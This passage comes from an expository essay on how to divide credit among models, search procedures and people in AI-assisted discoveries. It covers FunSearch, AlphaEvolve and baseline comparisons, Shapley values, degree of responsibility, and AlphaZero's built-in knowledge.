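4. Every four hours, the software discards the less successful half of its separate populations and restarts each from a good rule in one of the others.

For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it.

People also contributed between runs. On the related question of how fast cap sets can grow as *n* increases, FunSearch raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to symmetric solutions, the bound rose to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after people spotted the symmetry, but they found it in a program that the first search had produced.

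AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop on a larger scale. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's models can edit programs that span many files instead of a single function. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the other parts, which include manual preparation, a database that ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity, and prompts that combine advice about the task with earlier programs and their scores.

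Classical methods for evolving programs require people to design the random changes, which takes knowledge of the problem. A language model has learned common patterns from human code, so its changes are much less random. Some of the knowledge that engineers once had to write into the search procedure now comes from the training data.

### Ablation, substitution and replay

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. To analyse the winning design, he disabled the elements not connected to the main circuit, and was surprised that the circuit then worked less well. The design relied on subtle electromagnetic effects between parts that were not wired together, which he could not have seen from a diagram.

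Thompson carried out an ablation, which means removing one part and measuring what changes. A substitution test replaces a part with a simpler or different one, which is useful when the system cannot run without it. A replay restarts the system from a saved point with the same inputs to see whether a result was a lucky accident. Ablation and substitution help trace what caused a result. Replay is more useful for judging attributability because it can reveal whether the system has a lasting tendency to produce such results.

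Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch's language model with another, StarCoder, and found that their results were not very sensitive to the choice, provided the model had trained on enough code. They regard the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas" and believe it used little context about the problem. The discovery of the new cap set therefore depended little on that particular model, although using a language model at all may have mattered a great deal.

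*DeltaEvolve* (2026) reports an ablation of the AlphaEvolve loop on problems from five fields. Hiding the scores from the model made little difference as long as the prompts still contained the best earlier programs. When the software picked earlier programs at random instead, performance collapsed, even though the model could see their scores. In that system, much of the improvement depended on a selection rule that people had written.

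### Replacing the search with something simpler

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) replaced nearly the whole search procedure. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same plain prompts and a budget of $20 per problem.

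Their first baseline, repeated sampling, sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, starts with 20 programs. Each prompt for the next 20 includes three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. After ten rounds it starts over. Neither baseline selects programs by score until the final choice.

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

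| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

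The counts of four and six slightly overstate how well the baselines did. Each includes two ties and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central one. The baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on that problem by 438 to 402, but mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592, so all three methods did badly. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. The results suggest that, at this budget, ShinkaEvolve's elaborate procedure added little to what the model and the evaluator could do with simple repetition, but they do not establish that the baselines are better.

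This can be consistent with the ablation in *DeltaEvolve*, where performance collapsed without selection, because a part can be essential to one design even if another design reaches the same result without it. Removing selection from a system designed around it can leave a broken system, whereas the baselines were complete methods that never relied on it. The experiments also used different models and problems. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compares many versions of such systems on another benchmark, including some that keep records of hypotheses and plans. Each ablated version's best program scored between 0.857 and 0.877, and every type of system in the comparison reached that range.

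Gideoni and colleagues also used search to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. The scaffolds did well on the questions used to select them, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% on new ones. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer worked better. Because there were so few selection questions, the searches had largely picked scaffolds that had done well by chance.

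### What a hint adds

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square contains a lot of expert advice. It includes the best known total for the radii, 2.635, and suggestions about where to put large and small circles and which software routines to try. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

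Six runs are too few to measure the effect of the hints with any confidence. Suppose the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway. The chance that all three runs with hints would be among the four is

C(4,3) / C(6,3) = 4/20 = 0.2,

where C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Luck alone would produce a split this favourable to the hints one time in five.

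The same prompt made both baselines worse. For example, sequential sampling's score fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice after watching its particular mistakes. A different kind of help, a function that calculates the largest possible radii exactly, allowed repeated sampling to match ShinkaEvolve's best packing. Recording only that the prompt contained expert hints therefore leaves out how well the hints fitted the system.

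The search space had a more consistent effect than either the hints or the search procedure. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. All three also did better with a wider formulation of the uncertainty inequality. In *The FM Agent*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a different system to AlphaEvolve's formulation of that inequality and improved on AlphaEvolve's result only in the eleventh decimal place. People chose these formulations, so they deserve much of the credit for how far the searches got.

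### Inside 121 runs

A run's final score does not show how the system reached it. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical problems and programming contests. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains the programs, prompts and scores from each run. Their software, EvoReplay, can return to a saved point in a run and try something different.

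They sorted the edits into nine types:

- tuning numbers;
- refining an existing routine;
- replacing a core part of the algorithm;
- adding a component;
- making the program faster;
- fixing a bug;
- removing a component;
- reorganising the code;
- adding or dropping an outside software library.

A language model labelled the edits by type, and on a sample of 200 its labels agreed well overall with a person's. The most common type was tuning numbers. Replacing a core part of the algorithm was rarer but more likely to raise the score (odds ratio 1.55). Library changes had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 of them, and this was the only label for which the model's labelling did not agree well with the person's.

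In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were ones it had deleted earlier from an ancestor of the same program. In one run, a setting called the cooling rate changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992 a few steps later, and then repeated the cycle. The paper's main text describes the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, but its appendix says the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats may be lower. Under either definition, a long history of edits is poor evidence of a long series of new ideas.

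To separate new ideas from better settings, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure *s* containing adjustable numbers θ. If *f* is the score and *f*<sub>run</sub> is the best score of the entire run, the tuning gap is

Δ = *f*<sub>run</sub> − max<sub>θ</sub> *f*(*s*(θ)).

When Δ is zero or negative, adjusting the numbers in that one program is enough to match everything the run achieved.

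Researchers tested 36 programs taken from the middle of evolutionary search runs. For each program, a language model chose up to eight numbers to adjust, and a standard optimisation method tried 24 combinations of values for them. This tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases, the researchers compared the tuned program with the best program at the end of the run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13. One run on a geometry problem ended with a score of 0.521, while a program from the middle of that run scored 0.886 after tuning.

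On these mathematical problems, a routine optimiser could produce most of the gain from the later part of a run. But tuning does not account for the whole run's gain, because the tuned programs already contained whatever structure the model had given them by the middle of the run. Tuning each run's starting program would show more clearly how much that structure contributed.

### Whether breakthroughs recur

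Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the original prompt ten times for each. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the specific program is not.

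The 76% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares total scores and not gains. Suppose the parent program scored 90 and the breakthrough scored 100. A replay that scores 76 recovers 76% of the score but none of the improvement. In one of the paper's examples, the replays scored 96% of the original under the label "parent-revert", which suggests that they had merely gone back to the parent program. A better measure would be

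(replay − parent) / (breakthrough − parent).

One breakthrough in circle packing recurred with almost the same score. For most of the others, the published figures do not show whether the model would reliably find the improvement again or had found it once by luck.

Some gains also resembled Feldt's brakes. In the programming contests, the search used only scores from public tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on the contests' private tests, and in about three out of ten, the public score had risen while the private one had fallen. On one problem where this happened, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. ShinkaEvolve's program was new, but it looked good partly because of a weakness in the public tests.

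### Aletheia against its base model

Substitution tests also work on systems that do not evolve programs. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think, which lacks Aletheia's scaffold, the eigenweight prompts and the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered in a meaningful way. Deep Think solved eight of the 13, with about twice as much computing power per problem.

Feng and colleagues chose the 13 problems because Aletheia had solved them, which favoured Aletheia. Aletheia might not solve all 13 again, and Deep Think might solve some of the hundreds that Aletheia could not. The results are more informative when sorted by the kind of answer Aletheia had given.

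| Aletheia's answer | Problems | Deep Think solved |
|---|---|---|
| New in whole or in part | 4 | 3 |
| Independent rediscovery | 4 | 4 |
| Existing solution found in the literature | 5 | 1 |

Deep Think solved seven of the eight problems for which Aletheia had worked out an argument, but only one of the five for which Aletheia had found a published solution. The numbers are small, but on these problems the scaffold seems to have helped more with finding old solutions than with inventing new ones. The scaffold seems to have mattered more for some of the research papers. Deep Think reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three of five papers, and the contributions it failed to reproduce included the crucial part of Lee and Seo's.

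The number of solved problems also doesn't measure how well the scaffold rejects wrong answers, which is one of its main functions. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the questions and got more than 82% of those right. A system that answered every question could solve just as many and still leave people with far more errors to find.

### Larger budgets and stronger models

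A small test can easily miss a rare success. FunSearch found its cap set of 512 points in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

(136/140)ⁿ,

which is 75% for ten runs and drops below 5% only after more than 100. With one run per problem, Gideoni and colleagues could have missed results that ShinkaEvolve finds occasionally.

They think their conclusions probably hold at much larger budgets. As evidence, they cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment. But AlphaEvolve's own budget on the nine problems is unknown and was probably much higher than $20. Its kissing number of 593 is far above the 438 the baselines reached, and we cannot tell from the published comparison whether money, expert knowledge or the search procedure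 made the difference.

A stronger model could make the search procedure matter less or more. It might write in one attempt what a weaker model reaches over many rounds, which would make an elaborate search unnecessary. Or it might make better use of the earlier programs in its prompt, which would make selecting them well more valuable. The tests on evolutionary search used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have released stronger ones since. The best way to judge a particular result is to repeat the tests with the model that produced it and a budget close to the original.

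## Dividing credit when the parts depend on one another

Lenat credited 60% of Eurisko's win to himself and 40% to the program, and added that neither could have won alone. If so, removing either one would have lost the whole victory, and by that measure each deserves 100% of the credit. There may therefore have been no correct way to split it, even with perfect records.

### Additive and non-additive causes

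The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a well-known case against such percentages in 1974, when geneticists were arguing about how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of that paper, he compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man only mixes mortar for the other, it would be absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He argues that when causes interact, it is impossible in principle to say how much each contributed to a single event.

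The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the argument in 1988. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) begins with a case where it does make sense to ask how much each cause contributed. Gravity and electricity both contribute to a particle's acceleration. Physicists can calculate the gravitational force from the masses using Newton's law, independently calculate the electrical force from the charges using Coulomb's law, and then add the two. No similar law gives the height that water would produce in a plant without genes.

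Two imaginary plants show the difference between causes that add up and causes that don't.

| Treatment | Additive plant | Non-additive plant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Fertiliser only | 25 cm | 22 cm |
| Extra water only | 30 cm | 28 cm |
| Both | 35 cm | 60 cm |

Fertiliser adds 5 cm to the first plant with or without extra water, and extra water adds 10 cm with or without fertiliser, so a gardener can credit the fertiliser with a third of the 15 cm gain. For the second plant, fertiliser adds 2 cm without extra water and 32 cm with it. Extra water alone adds 8 cm, so the separate effects explain only 10 cm of the 40 cm gain. The other 30 cm appears only when the plant gets both treatments, and no fact about the plant determines which treatment should get the credit for it.

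Even for the additive plant, the table lets us divide credit only for the extra 15 cm. The first 20 cm also needed water and nutrients, but the table gives no way to divide the credit for it.

Statisticians often ask instead how much of the variation in height across a field of plants goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in conditions. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which plants and conditions happen to be in the field. He imagines one genotype that does better in the cold and another that does better in the warmth. If most of the plants grow in the cold, the first genotype looks superior, and the interaction between genotype and temperature almost disappears from the statistics. *Diversity and its causes* raises the further problem of whether the standard mixture of plants and conditions should be an even one, one that suits the researcher, or the one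 that history produced.

A survey of AI systems would have the same weakness. If all the systems used similar networks, most of the variation in their scores would come from other parts, and the networks would seem unimportant. Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent for an AI system would list its score with every combination of parts.

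### The Shapley value

Suppose a judge has a table of scores for every combination of a system's two parts, a network and search. The system scores 0 with neither part, 10 with the network alone, 20 with search alone, and 100 with both. The separate scores add up to 30, so the other 70 points appear only when the parts work together.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, and note how much the score rises when each arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders of arrival:

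share of part *i* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of parts, *v* is the score, and *S* is the set of parts that arrived before *i*. The sum runs over all *n*! orders, so two parts have two orders.

| Order of arrival | Network adds | Search adds |
|---|---|---|
| Network, search | 10 − 0 = 10 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Search, network | 100 − 20 = 80 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
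| Average | 90 / 2 = 45 | 110 / 2 = 55 |

The network gets 45 and search gets 55. Shapley proved that the rule that gives these shares is the only one that meets four reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each part's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

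Now suppose that search consists of a generator, which proposes candidates, and a selector, which picks among them, and that each is useless without the other. The network still scores 10, whether alone or with only one of the two. The generator and selector together still score 20, and all three parts score 100. The three parts can now be added in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Network adds | Generator adds | Selector adds |
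|---|---|---|---|
| Network, generator, selector | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Network, selector, generator | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Generator, network, selector | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Selector, network, generator | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Generator, selector, network | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Selector, generator, network | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 200 / 6 = 33.3 | 200 / 6 = 33.3 | 200 / 6 = 33.3 |

The network's share has fallen from 45 to 33.3, and search as a whole has risen to 66.7, though nothing in the system changed. The network adds 80 only if it arrives after all of search. That happens in half the orders when search counts as one part, but in only a third when it counts as two. If search has *k* parts that are useless without one another, the network's share is

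10 + 70 / (*k* + 1),

which is 20 for six parts and approaches 10 as the number grows. The same trick works in the other direction. If the judge instead counts the network as two halves that are useless without each other, search gets 20 + 70/3 = 43.3 and the network gets 56.7. A judge could therefore make either side the main contributor just by deciding how finely to count.

One remedy is to divide the credit between the network and search first, and then between the generator and the selector. This restores the 45 to 55 split, but someone still has to choose the groups, and in a real system the choice is often unclear. For example, a scoring program could belong with the search procedure that uses it or with the objective that people wrote.

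### A bound with one measurement missing

Credit for Gideoni and colleagues' results on the uncertainty inequality looks easy to divide between search and people. The inequality is about a function *f* and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Both must be at most zero at the origin and never negative beyond some distance from it. Let *A* be the smallest such distance for *f*, and *B* the smallest for its transform. The product *A* × *B* cannot be arbitrarily small, and mathematicians want to find the largest number *C* that it never falls below. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on *C*, and a smaller upper bound is a better result.

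Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger (2016), in *Hermite polynomials, linear flows on the torus, and an uncertainty principle*, looked for a function made from a bell curve and a short sum of standard polynomials. They chose the weights in the sum numerically and obtained a bound of 0.3523. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept this construction, and their system found slightly better weights, which lowered the bound to 0.3521. Because the two solutions were similar, Novikov and colleagues took them as evidence that the construction was nearly optimal.

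Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by allowing eight terms in the sum instead of four and rescaling the polynomials, which had caused numerical errors when the sum had more terms. With this formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

| | Ordinary numerical methods | Search with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulation | 0.3523 | 0.3521 |
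| Wider formulation | Not reported | 0.3482 |

Assigning credit in the order the steps happened gives search 0.0002 of the total improvement of 0.0041 (5%) and the human reformulation 0.0039 (95%). But this credits the reformulation with all of the improvement that required both search and the new formulation, simply because the reformulation came second.

The missing measurement is the bound that an ordinary numerical optimiser would reach in the wider formulation, without a language model. Call it *x*. Search's Shapley share of the improvement is then

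½ × [0.0002 + (*x* − 0.3482)].

If the optimiser reaches 0.3482 without help, search gets credit for 0.0001, or 2% of the improvement. If the optimiser gets no further than 0.3523, search gets credit for 0.00215, or 52%. The optimiser should do no worse than 0.3523, because the wider formulation still contains the old solution. Without knowing *x*, a judge cannot tell whether search contributed almost nothing or slightly more than half of the improvement.

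The reformulation can also count as one part or two. Suppose *x* is 0.3523 and the extra terms and the rescaling are useless without each other. Counting them as two parts instead of one cuts search's share of the credit from 52% to 37%.

All three search methods reached the same bound, so swapping one for another made no difference to it. Lewontin's objection applies to the inference that search therefore mattered little. All three methods used a language model to write programs, so we can't tell from these results what would happen without a language model.

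### Related evidence on the same inequality

Years before AlphaEvolve existed, people using ordinary methods and a different formulation had already found a much better bound for this inequality than Gideoni and colleagues' 0.3482. Cohn and Gonçalves (2017) state the problem in terms of √*C* in *An optimal uncertainty principle in twelve dimensions via modular forms*. Lee's history of the one-dimensional case, in *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026), credits their numerical work with a bound of 0.572990, which is 0.3283 when squared.

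Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used a formulation like Cohn and Gonçalves's, in which AlphaEvolve chose points where the function touches zero without crossing it. With six such points AlphaEvolve also reached 0.3283, and with twelve it reached 0.3216. Lee lists 0.3216 as the best known bound, though Georgiev and colleagues mention an announced but unpublished human result of 0.3102. The match at six points suggests that a good formulation can produce much of the result without a language model. It does not give *x*, because Gideoni and colleagues used a different formulation.

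In *NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026), a flexible search that included neural optimisation stalled at 0.3347. Roeling then rewrote the problem so that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, could handle it. This gave 0.3279, with an exact certificate that others can check. Roeling compares the result with the 2017 bound, not with AlphaEvolve's better one. The successful calculation used no neural network, so an ablation of that calculation would give the network no credit. Yet Roeling reports that the network's failure exposed the need for a new formulation. Any division of credit based on scores would miss this contribution, because the failed search helped by changing what Roeling did next.

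### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004. It applies to an outcome that either happens or does not. A part is decisive if removing it alone would prevent the outcome. If the part is not decisive, count the fewest other changes that would make it so while leaving the outcome in place. When that number is *k*, the part's degree of responsibility is

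1 / (*k* + 1).

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. A part that no such changes could make decisive has a degree of 0.

To apply this to the network and search, a judge has to pick a yes-or-no outcome, such as reaching a certain score.

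| Outcome | Network | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of at least 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of at least 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A score of at least 50 requires both parts, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1 because they are not shares of a total. For a score of at least 15, search alone is enough and the network alone is not, so the network has a degree of 0. Either part alone is enough for a score of at least 5, so removing one matters only if the other has already been removed.

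Counting search as two parts, a generator and a selector, cut the network's Shapley share by a quarter but changes none of its degrees. The degrees can still depend on how a judge counts parts, though. If search consisted of two copies of the same program, either of which would suffice, both would have to be removed before the network became decisive for a score of at least 5, so its degree for that score would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

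Chockler and Halpern's measure fits Lenat's remark better than his percentages do. If neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the win. The measure is less useful for measuring the size of a contribution, because a part that raises the score from 49 to 50 and one that raises it from 0 to 50 can both be decisive for reaching 50.

If the outcome is a bound below 0.35 in the uncertainty inequality, the wider formulation has a degree of 1, because language-model search in the original formulation stopped at 0.3521. Language-model search also has a degree of 1 if an ordinary optimiser fails to get below 0.35 in the wider formulation, but 0 if it succeeds. The optimiser run that would settle this is missing, and neither measure can replace it.

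### Reporting necessity, replaceability and baselines

A judge can still report what happened when somebody changed a part. For the bound of 0.3482, the evidence supports these statements.

| Part | Change | Bound reached | What a judge can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider formulation | Return to the original | 0.3521 | Necessary for the better bound with the search methods tested |
| ShinkaEvolve's search procedure | Use repeated or sequential sampling | 0.3482 | Replaceable on a budget of $20 |
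| Search with a language model | Use an ordinary numerical optimiser | Not reported | Unknown |

"Necessary" here means necessary with everything else held fixed. Cohn and Gonçalves got a better bound without this formulation, so it isn't the only way to get below 0.35. "Replaceable" means only that another part could do the same job. The part that did the job still contributed to the result.

A table with a score for every combination of parts would avoid having to choose a formula, but it soon becomes too large. The result on Knuth's puzzle had nine kinds of part, so keeping or removing each would give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Many would make no sense, such as a trained model with no training data. Judges will usually have to choose the few combinations that matter for their decision and publish those scores.

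They also have to say what took the place of each missing part. In the worked example, the network alone scored 10 when it answered once. Suppose the judge instead lets it answer many times and keeps the best answer, and that this scores 60. If the other scores stay the same, the network adds 60 when it comes first and 80 when it comes second, so its Shapley share rises from 45 to 70. The network and the search procedure are the same as before, but the judge is now comparing search with a stronger baseline.

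Researchers who report how much a part contributed should also report what they replaced it with, the budget and both scores. Others can rerun a comparison showing that ShinkaEvolve did no better than $20 of repeated sampling on this problem, but they would not know what to run if told only that search contributed 5%.

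## Looking inside the learned part of AlphaZero

Scores can show that a learned component mattered, but not what it learned. Google DeepMind's Go and chess programs allow a closer look than most. The developers listed the knowledge they had supplied and rated one program's network with and without search. Researchers later examined what the network had learned in training.

### Move 37

The best-known machine move in Go is move 37 from the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. It surprised Lee and the commentators and helped AlphaGo win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives it "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". This figure is an estimate from a network that had learned from expert games which moves people tend to play. It doesn't measure how often people had actually played such a move or how good the move was. Google DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's move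 78, which helped him win the fourth game.

Several parts of AlphaGo could have been responsible. A policy network proposed likely moves. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, and quick simulated games, called rollouts, gave a second estimate. A tree search used all of these to look ahead through possible moves and replies.

The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high estimated value to outweigh its low probability. AlphaGo's knowledge of human play therefore did not produce move 37 and, if anything, steered the search away from it. The search had to try the move anyway, and the value network and rollouts had to rate the resulting positions highly. The value network had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself, so its estimates were not simply a copy of human judgement.

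### What people gave AlphaZero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It used no rollouts and had a single network in place of the earlier two. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network trained for each game.

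The developers list the knowledge of each game that they built in:

- the complete rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it;
- a grid format for the network's input and output that matches the board;
- further details of the rules in that format, such as whether a player may still castle and how each piece moves;
- the typical number of legal moves, which sets the amount of random variation in training;
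- a maximum length, after which a chess or shogi game counts as a draw.

AlphaZero's designers also wrote the search procedure and chose the network's architecture. The objective was the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The designers did not specify that a queen is worth more than a knight or that a king needs protection.

### Search and self-play

For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value, *v*, which estimates the result of the game. The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to build a tree of possible continuations. It repeats three steps, 800 times for each move during AlphaZero's training:

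1. **Select:** Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest selection score, then do the same in the next position, until reaching one that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Evaluate:** Run the network on the new position to get its move probabilities and value.
3. **Update:** Go back along the path, adding one to the count for each move and adjusting its average value.

The selection score of a move *a* is

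*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gives that move. *N*(*a*) is how many times the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all moves in that position, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried.

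Consider what happens to a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose it has one rival, with a probability of 0.5, both have the same average value, and the search has so far tried only the rival, *n* times. The unlikely move gets the higher score once

0.0001 > 0.5 / (1 + *n*),

which first happens when *n* reaches 5,000. From then on, its fate depends mainly on its value. If the network rates the resulting position badly, the search goes back to the rival. If the rating is high, the search keeps returning to the new move.

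AlphaGo's selection rule was almost the same as AlphaZero's. To play Move 37, AlphaGo needed both the rule, written by people, that eventually gives an unlikely move a trial, and the value estimates that determined whether the search went on to favor the move.

To train AlphaZero, the developers started with random numbers in the network and had the program play itself, using search to choose every move. They then adjusted the network to reduce

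(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the network's value *v* is close to *z*, the game's result. In the second term, *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for a move, and π(*a*) is the search's probability for the same move, based on how often the search tried it. This term is smallest when the two probabilities match. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large.

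If the network gives a move a probability of 1% and the search raises it to 30%, training pushes the network's probability towards 30%. The next search starts from the improved probability and can look further ahead. A search of 800 steps would rarely reach a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so during training the developers mixed random noise into the probabilities for the current position.

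Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation formula people had refined by hand. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

### The network with and without search

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives Elo ratings for the complete program and for its network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

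| Go player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also learned from human games | 4,858 |
| The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points, but even without it the network came within 89 points of the version that beat Fan Hui, which did use search. The network had therefore learned a great deal about which moves are good.

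Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so dividing the network's 3,055 by the program's 5,185 does not show that the network accounts for 59% of the program's strength. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all the predicted results unchanged but raise the network's share to 66%.

The ratings also don't include a figure for search alone, and it isn't obvious what should replace the network in such a test. With an untrained network, the same search plays more or less at random, as AlphaGo Zero did when training began, so search looks worthless. But earlier Go programs reached a strong amateur level by combining tree search with rules of thumb that people had written, which makes search look quite valuable.

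Switching off the search during a game also doesn't remove its influence on the network. The network reached 3,055 without search by learning to match the output of millions of earlier searches, so the rating doesn't show what it could have learned without them.

Another comparison shows the role of human games more clearly. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human players' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered common human corner sequences, called joseki, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It can't have copied any of these from human games, because it trained without them.

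### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is wrong. In his account, a mind's abilities depend on four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three.

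AlphaGo Zero had plenty of built-in structure. Its programmers wrote the tree search, which training did not alter, and supplied the rules and the structure of the board. They gave the network convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board, so the network can recognise a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. They also had the program treat rotated and reflected Go positions as equivalent, but left this out for chess, where such positions are not equivalent. Marcus adds that most of the researchers knew Go well and that one of them was the professional player Fan Hui.

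He contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had no built-in rules or tree search and worked from the screen pixels, the score and the available joystick moves. He suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go, failed, and did not report it, but he offers no evidence. His main inference is that some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from what people had built into it.

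The developers' tests support that inference. They trained four networks of different designs on the same set of games. People chose to use a newer type of layer, which added more than 600 Elo points, and to combine the policy and value networks, which added about 600 more. Some of the built-in knowledge may have mattered less. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, yet it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The two programs differed in other ways, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of using the symmetries.

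Google DeepMind's later program MuZero answers part of the objection. It plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model it has learned, so people do not need to supply the rules its search uses to look ahead. Its range of games also weakens Marcus's suggestion that board games and video games would need different built-in machinery. But MuZero still uses a tree search that people wrote.

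Other researchers have trained chess networks that play well without any search during the game, which shows that a network can hold a great deal of chess skill by itself. But these networks learned from moves or positions labelled by a conventional chess engine, which used search to produce the labels. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, they depended on search carried out before the game.

Marcus is therefore right that these programs were far from blank slates, but this doesn't show that what they learned belongs to their designers. He argues that people are also born with a lot of built-in machinery, and nobody concludes from this that a grandmaster's ideas aren't the grandmaster's own. The tree search also contains nothing about any particular corner sequence, and the rules of Go imply the best sequences only in the way Knuth's paragraph implied the rule for odd m.

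### Human concepts in the network

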